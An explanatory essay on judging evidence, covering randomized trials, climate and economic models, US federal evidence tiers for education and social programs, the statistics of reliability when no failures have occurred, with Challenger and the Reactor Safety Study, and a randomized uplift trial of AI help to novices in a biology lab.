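The standard reply is that a trial's margin of error already allows for chance imbalances. The statistician Stephen Senn illustrates this with a dice game in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials* (2012). A player must state the probability that a red die and a black die add up to 10. Three of the 36 combinations do, so the answer is 1 in 12. If the player sees the red die first, the answer changes to zero for a 1, 2 or 3 and to 1 in 6 for a 4, 5 or 6. If the red die has been rolled but is hidden, the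 answer is still 1 in 12. The red die represents a patient's unmeasured characteristics, which don't need to be balanced as long as the statistician knows how chance distributes them.

Senn (2026), in *Randomisation in Clinical Trials*, adds that the combined effect of the hidden factors matters, not their number. That effect shows in the data, because the same factors also make patients *within* each group differ. Suppose blood pressure varies among patients with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 patients in each group, the difference that chance produces between the two averages will usually be within about 2.8 points, whether one gene causes the variation or a thousand small influences do. Any further factors that affected blood pressure would make patients vary more, and the margin of error would widen. Senn notes that if the groups were known to be perfectly balanced, the usual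 margin would be too wide.

Senn also thinks Worrall misunderstands how trials run. Patients usually arrive one at a time over months or years, so researchers can't match them all beforehand, or randomize again if they dislike the allocation. But he agrees with Worrall that trials cannot meet every need for evidence, and that researchers must adjust for important differences they have measured.

Senn's reply succeeds against the objection about balance. It also shows that randomizing gives us good reason to believe the 5% false-positive rate used in the Bayesian calculation. In an observational study, confounding could make that rate 10% or 60%, and nobody would know which. Worrall is still right that a randomized trial can't do without background knowledge, because the trial supplies the factor of 16 but not the prior.

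### Economies and climates

In some fields, conclusions have to depend mostly on the prior, because nobody can run a controlled trial of the whole system. There is only one global climate, and central banks do not set interest rates at random. Climate scientists and macroeconomists, who study whole economies, therefore rely on models, sets of equations that describe how the parts of a system affect each other.

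Climate scientists have earned trust in their models partly through predictions that could have failed. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the Earth's surface but cool the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above about 10 to 15 kilometers. A brighter Sun would have warmed both layers. Later measurements matched their prediction. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen and colleagues correctly predicted that its haze would temporarily cool the planet by about half a degree Celsius.

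Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched what happened. The number rose to 14 when the team allowed for errors in the assumed levels of greenhouse gases and other influences, which depend on human choices and volcanoes as well as physics.

People can also test parts of the models separately. For example, laboratories can measure how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, much as engineers can test a reactor's valves without causing a meltdown. Different kinds of evidence also agree. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues used Bayes's theorem to combine evidence from the physics of clouds and other processes, the warming since the 1800s, and ancient climates. They concluded that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by 2.6 to 3.9 degrees Celsius in the long run. These sources have different weaknesses, so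 a single error is unlikely to explain their agreement.

Climate models have failed in some respects too. Arctic sea ice shrank faster than most had projected, and their projections of rainfall differ for many regions. Several of the newest models project more warming than other evidence supports, largely because clouds are too small and complicated to simulate directly. Trusting the models' global average therefore doesn't justify trusting a forecast for one valley.

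Macroeconomics has a weaker record, though it includes one famous success. In the 1960s many economists believed that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting somewhat higher inflation, because the two had moved in opposite directions for decades. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued from theory that this would stop working once people expected the inflation and built it into wages and prices. In 1975 the United States had both high unemployment, at 8.5%, and high inflation, at 9.1%. Friedman and Phelps had used theory to predict that the correlation would break down, which data on the correlation alone could not have shown.

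Economists can also test some components. In 2001 the American government mailed tax rebates in an order that depended on a digit of each taxpayer's Social Security number, which is effectively random. David Johnson, Jonathan Parker and Nicholas Souleles found that households spent 20% to 40% of the money on everyday goods and services within about three months of its arrival. Adding up these households' responses does not give the effect on the whole economy, though, because prices and interest rates may rise when everyone spends more. The same problem arises with the cocoa farmers, whose larger harvests drive down the price.

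Economists are much worse at predicting crises. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani studied 153 recessions in 63 countries and found that the consensus of private forecasters had predicted only five by April of the year before. Before 2008, many central banks' models almost entirely left out the possibility that banks might collapse. People, unlike carbon dioxide molecules, also change their behavior in response to policies and forecasts. A central bank has much better grounds for believing that a sharp rise in interest rates will lower inflation than for believing any forecast of growth two years ahead.

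## Evidence tiers in US federal law and grants

In 2015, Congress wrote a hierarchy of evidence into the Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal law on schools. The hierarchy limits how school districts can spend some of their federal money. The act is one of several tiered-evidence programs, which tie money or permission to defined levels of evidence.

### Four levels of evidence for schools

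The U.S. Code's *General Provisions* (2024) set out four ways in which a school activity can count as "evidence-based".

| Level | What has to support the activity | Enough for school-improvement money? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | At least one well-designed and well-implemented experimental study | Yes |
| Moderate | At least one well-designed and well-implemented quasi-experimental study | Yes |
| Promising | At least one well-designed and well-implemented correlational study with statistical controls for selection bias | Yes |
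| Demonstrates a rationale | High-quality research findings or a positive evaluation suggesting that it is likely to work, plus ongoing efforts to examine its effects | No |

In practice, an experimental study here is a randomized trial. A quasi-experimental study compares groups that were not randomly assigned, such as pupils just above and just below a cutoff. For the first three levels, the study must also have found a statistically significant effect on student outcomes or "other relevant outcomes".

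The last column shows where the hierarchy affects spending. Title I, the largest federal program for schools with many poor pupils, pays out about $18 billion a year. Under the U.S. Code, each state must reserve at least 7% of its share for school improvement, which comes to well over $1 billion nationally. Nearly all of the reserve goes to schools with very low results or graduation rates, or with groups of pupils who are doing badly. These schools may spend it only on activities at the first three levels. Rules elsewhere in the act are looser, and North Dakota tells its districts that some programs only encourage evidence-based choices.

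The fourth level gives theory a legal standing that it lacks in the evidence pyramid. A district can start a program because it has a plausible mechanism, as long as someone keeps checking the results. For example, a district might reason that pupils miss school because they have no safe way to get there, cite research on transport and attendance, and pay for a bus. Nobody needs to have evaluated the bus first, but the district has to track attendance afterwards. Congress did not extend this option to the schools in most trouble, at least for the reserved money.

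The list is a cruder ranking of evidence than the medical ones. It omits systematic reviews, which doctors put at the top, and one good trial with a significant result is enough for the highest level, however many other trials found nothing. Suppose ten teams each run a good trial of a useless program and measure one outcome. Each trial has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the program's favor, so the chance that at least one gets such a result is 22%. Federal criteria do exclude some programs with bad results. American Institutes for Research's *Every Student Succeeds Act Evidence Requirements Across Federal Programs* (2019) lists a condition that causal studies show no "overriding negative effects". But the program would still qualify if the other nine trials found no effect, because that is not a negative effect.

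The two middle levels, "moderate" and "promising", also combine methods that differ widely in how well their results match those of randomized trials. Studies that use a cutoff have matched trials closely, while statistical adjustment often failed to reproduce the trial results in LaLonde's test of job training. Yet a cutoff study and a comparison of matched schools can both count as "moderate" evidence, and "promising" evidence may rest on adjustment alone.

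### Grants that grow with the evidence

Congress took the first three levels from a grant program, according to Education Week (2016). The idea for that program came partly from the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, which proposed three tiers of social spending to the new Obama administration in January 2009. Congress enacted six programs of this kind between 2009 and 2011, by Baron's count. The largest grants pay to expand programs with strong evidence and test them again at the larger scale. Smaller grants pay to run and rigorously test less proven programs, which can apply for more money if they pass. Unlike a new drug, an untested program can therefore start at once on a small scale, and the evidence determines how much it may grow.

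The Investing in Innovation Fund, or i3, applied evidence tiers to education grants. It made 172 grants worth $1.4 billion between 2010 and 2016. In the first round, applicants could ask for up to $5 million for a Development grant, $30 million for a Validation grant and $50 million for a Scale-up grant. Two-thirds of the grants went to new ideas in the lowest tier, but almost three-quarters of the money went to the two upper tiers. Every grantee had to pay for an independent evaluation. The Education Innovation and Research program replaced i3 in 2017 and kept the same structure.

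Home visiting programs send nurses or other trained visitors to pregnant women and new parents, usually over many months. In 2007, Congress approved a $10 million pilot for programs that randomized trials had shown to produce large and lasting benefits for children. The national program that followed had a budget of $400 million by 2017. A state may spend up to a quarter of its grant on promising new models, which it has to evaluate, and must spend the rest on models that a federal review has approved.

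The Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, which had a budget of $101 million in 2017, funds some organizations to replicate programs with earlier evidence of effectiveness and others to test new ones. Its evidence rules did not protect it from politics. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services told more than 80 grantees that their five-year grants would end early, which would have cut off evaluations in progress. Several federal judges ruled against the department in 2018.

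### How often the funded programs worked

Goodson, McCormick and colleagues (2024), in *Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund*, collected the results of the 148 projects with completed evaluations. They counted a project as a success if it had at least one statistically significant benefit for students and no significant harm, after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

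| Grant | Earlier evidence needed | Projects evaluated | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | No proof of better student outcomes | 99 | 15 (15%) |
| Validation | Moderate | 40 | 19 (48%) |
| Scale-up | Strong | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| All | | 148 | 39 (26%) |

Programs with earlier evidence succeeded more than three times as often as new ones, so the tiers were of some use to the department in predicting what would work. Part of the gap arose because larger projects can detect smaller effects, and because 36 evaluations, nearly all in the Development tier, did not meet the standards of the federal What Works Clearinghouse. Those projects could not count as successes whatever they achieved. But even if all 36 were Development projects, leaving them out would only raise that tier's success rate to 15 of 63, or 24%.

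The upper tiers together had 24 successes in 49 projects, so programs that had already done well in a study failed to show a clear benefit about half the time when somebody tried them again. Some of those programs may have had small benefits that didn't reach statistical significance. The failure rate is still a concern because, under the education act, one earlier success can qualify a program indefinitely.

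Goodson and colleagues also doubt that every program was fully tested at scale. About two-thirds of the Scale-up grantees left a fairly large number of participating schools, teachers or students out of the evaluation, often without explaining why. The successes were also of little help in designing the next program. Most projects combined several components, such as teacher training, coaching and a new curriculum, and Goodson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the features that distinguished the successful ones.

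The success rate was only 26%, but the $1.4 billion in grants paid for services to students as well as for research. A fund that had not required evaluations would have spent the same money without learning which 39 projects to continue. By 2023, 76% of the i3 evaluations had met the clearinghouse's standards, compared with 42% of all the studies it had rated. The design was weaker at moving successful projects into higher tiers. Only 38% of the successful Development and Validation grantees went on to win a higher-tier grant.

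#### Per Scholas

The best-known success of tiered funding is a job training program run by Per Scholas, a nonprofit that began in New York. It trains low-income adults for work in information technology and helps them find jobs. According to Baron, people in the program earned an average of $4,800 (27%) more than the control group in the third year after random assignment, which implies that the control group earned a little under $18,000.

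Per Scholas had the largest gains of the four providers in the project. Picking the best of four results tends to exaggerate the effect, but Per Scholas had also raised earnings in an earlier trial with different participants, so luck is a poor explanation. A more serious limit is that Per Scholas screened applicants before the lottery. The trial measured the training's effect on people who could pass the screening, so a city that offered it to every unemployed adult should expect smaller gains.

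The teen pregnancy grants had some clear successes too. In one program, counselors used an interviewing technique to help young mothers think through their plans and gave them easier access to contraception. Twenty months after random assignment, 21% had become pregnant again, compared with 38% of the control group. But Amy Farb and Amy Margolis reported in 2016 that only 12 of the 41 evaluations from the first round of grants found a positive effect on behavior, and eight of those 12 concerned new programs. Unlike in i3, earlier evidence did not predict success.

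### Family First and the Evidence Act

In 2018 Congress applied tiers to a much larger stream of money. Until then, states could use the main federal fund for foster care mostly after a child had been removed from home. The Family First Prevention Services Act lets them also claim half the cost of services meant to prevent the removal, such as treatment for a parent's drug addiction, mental health care and coaching in parenting skills. A service qualifies only if a new federal clearinghouse has given it one of three ratings:

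- "Promising" requires one sound study with a comparison group.
- "Supported" requires a randomized trial or, if none is available, a rigorous quasi-experiment, with an effect that lasts at least six months after the service ends.
- "Well-supported" requires two such studies, and in at least one of them the effect must last a year.

At least half of the spending a state claims must be for well-supported services, a rule Congress phased in. States must also evaluate the services they choose, unless the government waives this requirement for a well-supported one. Family First has no equivalent of the education act's fourth level, so states cannot use it to fund a service backed by a good theory but no study.

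The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, usually called the Evidence Act, works differently, and people often credit it with more than it does. It requires the 24 largest federal agencies to:

- publish a "learning agenda", a list of the questions they need to answer and how they plan to answer them, every four years
- publish a yearly plan of their evaluations
- assess their capacity to produce and use evidence
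- appoint an evaluation officer, a chief data officer and a senior official for statistics.

It also makes government data open by default, with protections for privacy.

The Evidence Act has no tiers. It doesn't require an agency to run randomized trials, to stop paying for a program that failed one, or to prefer a program that passed. It also provided no dedicated budget for evaluations. An agency can publish good questions, ignore the answers, and still comply fully. Supporters would say that these limited requirements are sensible in a law that covers everything from defense to farm subsidies, where a single ranking of study designs would often make little sense. But the act therefore depends on people inside each agency who want to know the answers and have the staff to find them.

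### Objections to the tiers

If Congress sets the standard high, few programs can meet it. Education Week reported in 2016 that very few models for improving schools had reached the act's top level. A low standard admits programs with weak evidence. When the federal health department approved 28 models for the teen pregnancy program in 2010, the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy complained that only two had strong evidence, and Baron lists such dilution among the movement's setbacks. Defenders of tiers answer that having several lets a program with weaker evidence receive a small grant while researchers test it, and that the list of strong programs grows as results come in. America Forward's *Setting the Right Standard* (2026), an advocacy paper, proposes adding an "evidence-building" category to the federal job-training law for programs with a strong rationale but less proof.

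A related worry is that officials will come to favor whatever is easy to study. *Scientific Findings and Classroom Practice* says that more research behind an intervention might not mean it is better: "it might just mean it's easier to study". Researchers can use a lottery to study a tutoring program with a waiting list, but not a change in how a state funds its schools. The moderate and promising levels partly address this, because they allow researchers to compare states before and after such a change. The i3 projects were also more ambitious than the objection suggests, since about a quarter of them set out to turn around struggling schools. But grant applicants still have to describe a program that somebody can deliver to one group and withhold from another, which excludes many of the larger things a government might do.

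#### Clearinghouses that disagree

The clearinghouses that decide which studies are good enough often disagree. Mansi Wadhwa, Jingwen Zheng and Thomas Cook compared ratings of 1,359 educational programs, of which 83% had been rated by only one clearinghouse. When two or more had rated the same program, their ratings were similar only about 30% of the time. The clearinghouses reviewed much the same evidence and disagreed mostly because they had different rules about whether a high rating required a second study or a lasting effect.

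Two reviews within the federal health department measure how long a program's effects last from different starting points. For a home-visiting model that relies on randomized trials, the effect has to last at least a year after families enroll. For the top Family First rating, it has to last a year after the service ends. If a program visits families for two years and the benefits disappear when the visits stop, it could meet the first requirement but would fail the second.

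Neither rule is a mistake. Temporary help may be worth paying for if it gets a baby safely through its first two years. But officials who see only the label "evidence-based" won't know which rule a program met. America Forward wants agencies to adopt shared tiers and a common vocabulary, which would make labels easier to compare. However, any error in a shared rule would affect every program, and there would be no disagreement between rules to prompt someone to ask why.

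#### Developers who test their own programs

The education act sets no rule about who must carry out the study. Rebecca Wolf and colleagues found in 2020 that when developers ran or commissioned evaluations of their own educational programs, the effects were substantially larger on average than in independent evaluations. They also found evidence that this was not simply because developers had tested better programs. A developer might choose an outcome close to what the program teaches, or leave a disappointing study unpublished.

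i3 shows that a funder can do much about this. In 94% of the projects, neither the grantee nor the developer collected or analyzed the outcome data, and all but one evaluator registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to bury a bad result or hunt for a good one. The grantee still chose and paid the evaluator. A district that buys a reading program on the strength of a single "strong" study has none of these protections unless it checks for them.

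#### Research that schools don't use

Some critics accept the quality of the evidence but doubt that it changes anything. Education Next's *Meet the Three Teachers Who Use the “What Works Clearinghouse”* reports that its author, who has trained teachers and school leaders since the twentieth century, has never met one who used the site. Tyler and Drew (2026), in *The most important lesson from 20 years of federally funded educational RCTs*, recall that in early 2025 a society of education researchers urgently asked some members for examples of federally funded research that had made a real difference in schools, and write that there really weren't any.

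That objection is harsher than its evidence supports. Researchers who can't quickly name a famous case may still have influenced many small, unrecorded decisions, and teachers can use a curriculum their district chose from a website without visiting the site themselves. But the objection does identify a gap in the tiers, which can stop a school from spending certain funds on an unsupported program but don't make anyone at the school want a better one.

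### The federal evidence bodies in late 2026

The society was looking for examples because the Institute of Education Sciences, which runs the What Works Clearinghouse, was about to lose nearly all its staff. GAO, Congress's audit office, published the fullest account of the cuts, *Institute of Education Sciences*, on December 1, 2026. Starting in February 2025, the Education Department ended 108 of the institute's contracts without consulting its acting director. The staff fell from 192 to 22, mostly through layoffs in March. The center that collects national statistics on schools went from 104 people to 12.

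The department had decided that the institute needed only 20 people to do what the law requires. GAO found no documentation or analysis to support that number. In September 2025 the institute began hiring again because it lacked necessary skills, and at least seven of the first nine people it hired were employees it had laid off. It also advertised at least 12 more jobs and revived some of the contracts.

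The clearinghouse followed a similar course. In June 2025 the department approved restoring its website and reviewer training, but the contract involved "no reviewing of education research", according to Youth Today's *Education Department reinstates some research and data activities* (2025). Reviewing had resumed by the following winter. The clearinghouse's long-term role is less certain. In February 2026 Amber Northern, whom the department had asked for a reform plan, recommended that it concentrate on practical guides for teachers and stop acting as what Education Next (2026) called "an arbiter of which studies are scientifically rigorous". Chalkbeat's *U.S. Department of Education releases vision for reshaping federal research* (2026) reports that the department thanked Northern but did not commit to the plan.

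The institute now lacks leaders and plans more than money. Congress gave it roughly $790 million for fiscal 2026, according to IHEP's *Lawmakers maintain support for Institute of Education Sciences* (2026). But in September 2026 two people were filling five of its six leadership posts, and by December it still had no strategic direction or workforce plan. GAO recommended that it produce both.

Grants have also become less predictable. Lieberman (2026), in *Trump's Ed. Dept. Is Still Disrupting Grants*, reports that the Education Department has slowed its abrupt cancellations but now uses quieter procedures that lead to fewer new awards and less stable funding. The administration is also working to change how federal grants operate, and groups told Sparks (2026), in *The Future of Education Research*, that the proposal could "weaken scientific integrity". Tiered grants are especially exposed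 to this uncertainty because a program needs several grants over perhaps ten years to reach the top tier, and an evaluation that loses its funding halfway may yield nothing.

None of the cuts changed the definition of evidence in the education act. A district that wants school-improvement money still needs a well-designed study with a significant result, and someone has to judge the study's design. If the federal clearinghouse stops doing this, the job will fall to state officials, the compilers of private lists such as the one at Johns Hopkins University, or the companies selling the programs.

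## What testing without a failure can show

A school program reaches the top evidence tiers because researchers observed an effect, such as a rise in test scores, but engineers who certify an aircraft's flight controls have to rely on the absence of failures. Even a long run without a failure can prove little when the tolerable failure rate is very low.

### The rule of three

In the 1990s, some surgeons who had taken up keyhole surgery reported series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a formula for how common a complication they had not yet seen might still be. The derivation assumes that every trial (an operation, a flight or an hour of running) has the same probability of failure, *p*, and that the trials are independent.

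1. The probability of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.
2. Find the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time, by setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.
3. Take natural logarithms, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

If a procedure has no failures in *n* trials, 3/*n* is an approximate 95% upper bound on its failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%, because a procedure that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of having no failures in 300 trials. The approximation works well for more than about 30 trials.

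The bound is a worst case, so a best guess would be lower. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson imagine a hospital that puts 100 low-risk heart patients in ordinary beds without monitors and sees no cardiac arrests. The risk could be as high as 3% but is probably much lower, so they suggest 2/(5*n*) as a single estimate, which is 0.4% here.

However, a single estimate can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. In another of their examples, the national risk of an avoidable death from sepsis is 1 in 100, and a hospital that has changed its procedures has no such deaths among 50 patients. Their formula gives an estimated risk of 0.8%, which they take to suggest an improvement. But even if the changes had no effect, the hospital would have about a 60% chance of the same result.

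Combining worst-case bounds causes another problem for engineers, because adding up the bounds for 20 parts amounts to assuming that all 20 are at their worst at once. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends putting everything already known into a Bayesian prior instead, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". That is good advice where people have solid knowledge, as they do for a small change to a familiar operation. For a new and complicated machine, people usually disagree about how much is known.

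### A billion hours

Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this figure comes from dividing the tolerable rate of accidents from all of an aircraft's systems, one in 10 million hours, among about 100 different failures that could each cause one.

By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one per billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is more than 340,000 years for one unit running day and night, or more than 340 years for a thousand units. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

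Two papers from 1993 reached the same conclusion about critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA used a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 tested at once. They assumed that the software receives a steady stream of inputs and has the same small chance of failing on each. If that chance varied during a flight, they point out, engineers would need even more testing.

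In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how long a program that has run for *t* hours without failing is likely to keep running. They assumed a constant failure rate, tests that resemble real use, and an observer with no earlier opinion about the rate. The probability of running another *s* hours without failure is then *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million.

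An engineer who runs such a test and still expects a million hours must have expected nearly that much beforehand. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior, as it does for homeopathy, but here the prior favors the product. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a good development method can justify so strong a prior. If a method's first ten products all met their targets, an observer who started with no opinion should still give the eleventh a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target.

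#### Debugging and backup versions

Engineers can fix each fault that testing uncovers, but the faults that remain are those that rarely cause failures. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that reaching their target would mean removing 23 bugs, the last of which would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and then the failure-free hours from before the fix provide little evidence that the changed program is reliable.

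Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the answer that most versions give. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each, and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One likely reason is that some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly.

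Testing can't establish that versions are independent either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about 300 times as often as independent versions would fail together, but a team that tested them for 100 years would probably not see a joint failure.

The problem is much easier for a system that acts rarely and is quick to test, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines under which designers could not assume that such software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure would support that figure, and a laboratory might be able to run that many. A plant that needs a lower risk must also have a separate safety system.

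### Parts, fault trees and design rules

Nobody can test a whole aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers test its parts and calculate the failure rate of the whole. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps. If 300 pumps each run for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, without a failure, then a pump probably fails no more than once in 100,000 hours.

The engineers then draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the disaster and works down to the combinations of failures that would cause it. They multiply the probabilities where two parts must both fail, and add them where either failure is enough. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. This calculation is a form of mechanistic evidence, and its result will be wrong if the diagram omits a cause of failure. If 1% of pump failures come from dirty fluid that reaches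 both pumps, the pumps will fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, therefore does not rely on calculation alone. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) tells designers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and to show that the failure would not be catastrophic. They must also look for causes that could disable a system and its backup together, such as a burst tire or a maintenance error. A calculated rate of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

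The main aviation standard sets no numerical reliability target for software and instead requires developers to follow and document good practice. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation, which is that the available prediction methods do not give results that deserve confidence. Littlewood and Strigini object that aircraft still need the very low failure rate, and that good practice falls far short of demonstrating it.

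Airliners have nevertheless become extremely safe. The FAA has kept the same probability figures since Concorde because, it says, safety in service has been acceptable. This record supports the combination of rules, calculations and judgment, but it can't show that any particular calculation was right. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Boeing had not classified such a malfunction as catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and counteract it, a mistake that longer testing of the sensor would not have exposed.

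### The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers extended fault trees into probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. They list events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and work out what happens if each safety system works or fails. If a pipe broke once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling failed once in 1,000 times it was needed, the two would happen together once in a million years.

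The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full-scale assessment of this kind. It put the probability of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to the press release, someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident.

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. The study often lacked adequate data, and its analysts could not put numbers on failures with a shared cause. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable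 (NRC 1979).

*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an industry-side reply by Science Applications, Inc., argued that the study had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12. But it also found the study's error range too narrow by a factor of 13, so critics and defenders agreed that the uncertainty was much larger than the study had stated.

The NRC still supported wider use of risk assessment, especially for comparing designs and deciding which accidents deserved most attention. Comparisons can be correct even when the estimates of total risk are wrong. If engineers underestimate how often a valve fails, they will underestimate the risk of every design that uses it, but they may still rank the designs correctly.

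Two months after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had by then run for perhaps 400 to 500 reactor-years, so at the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of a melted core was about 2%. One accident is too few to prove the estimate wrong. But the study's account of how a reactor could fail had been more useful than its estimate of how often one would. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the study had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident, and this restored its credibility.

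### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

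All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely, but that record could not settle the disagreement. The 95% upper bound on the risk of failure was still about 12% per flight, and even if the true risk was 1 in 100, there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

There was also evidence from earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and a rate just below 1 in 100 was possible with special care. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

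The shuttle's record was also worse than the count of safe returns suggested. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals, called O-rings, in the joints of its booster rockets. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the O-ring's radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. The seals were not supposed to erode either, so each eroded seal counted as a failure, even though the shuttle returned safely.

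For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers 1 in 300, and an outside consultant 1 or 2 in 100. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

### When the system or its surroundings change

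The rule of three applies to future trials only if they resemble the past ones. Suppose a machine passes 300 tests, all in warm weather, and then spends 10% of its working life in the cold. The tests put an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate in warm weather but give no information about the cold, where it might fail every time. Its overall failure rate could be nearly 11%, and more tests in warm weather would never bring the upper bound on that rate below 10%.

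Challenger's last launch was about 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than any before it, and cold rubber seals a joint less well. Even a much longer record of launches in mild weather would have been poor evidence about how the joints would perform that morning.

Software is especially vulnerable to such changes. Engineers can build a bridge to carry three times its expected load, which also protects it in somewhat unusual conditions. A program has no comparable margin, because it can handle one input correctly and fail on another that is almost the same. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody knew how to measure the difference between two environments well enough to apply a reliability figure from one to the other.

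The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, used guidance software that had worked on the smaller Ariane 4. The new rocket picked up sideways speed much faster, and about 37 seconds into the flight a number became too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The backup guidance computer shut down, and the main one, which ran the same software, shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second later. The rocket then veered off course and broke up.

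## Randomized trials of what AI helps people do

Some of the risks people fear from AI depend on what a person does with it, which makes them easier to study than failures that don't appear in tests. One fear is that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, will let an untrained person do dangerous work that used to take years of training. Researchers can test this much as they would test a drug, by giving some people access to AI, withholding it from others and comparing how well the two groups do. They call this an uplift trial, after the improvement that AI is supposed to bring, and they use the same design to measure benefits such as faster programming.

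### 153 beginners in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site ran what was then the largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory. It recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Participants worked without an instructor for eight weeks on five tasks that together model laboratory work with viruses.

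Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. The organizers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices, and only 4 of the 76 later reported having used AI occasionally. The staff who judged the results did not know whose work they were judging. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests, so those filters can't account for a poor result.

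The main outcome was finishing three core tasks. Of the people with AI, 4 finished (5.2%), compared with 5 of those without it (6.6%).

According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. One leading biology benchmark, a fixed set of test problems for scoring AI models, cost $2.9 million. But developers can rerun a benchmark on a new model for very little money, while a new trial needs new people.

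#### What the null result leaves open

Dividing the completion rate with AI by the rate without it gives a relative risk of 0.79, so people with AI were slightly less likely to finish. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of beginners can finish without AI, this interval implies that between about 1.6% and 17% can finish with it. The trial is therefore compatible with AI seriously hindering beginners or more than doubling their success rate.

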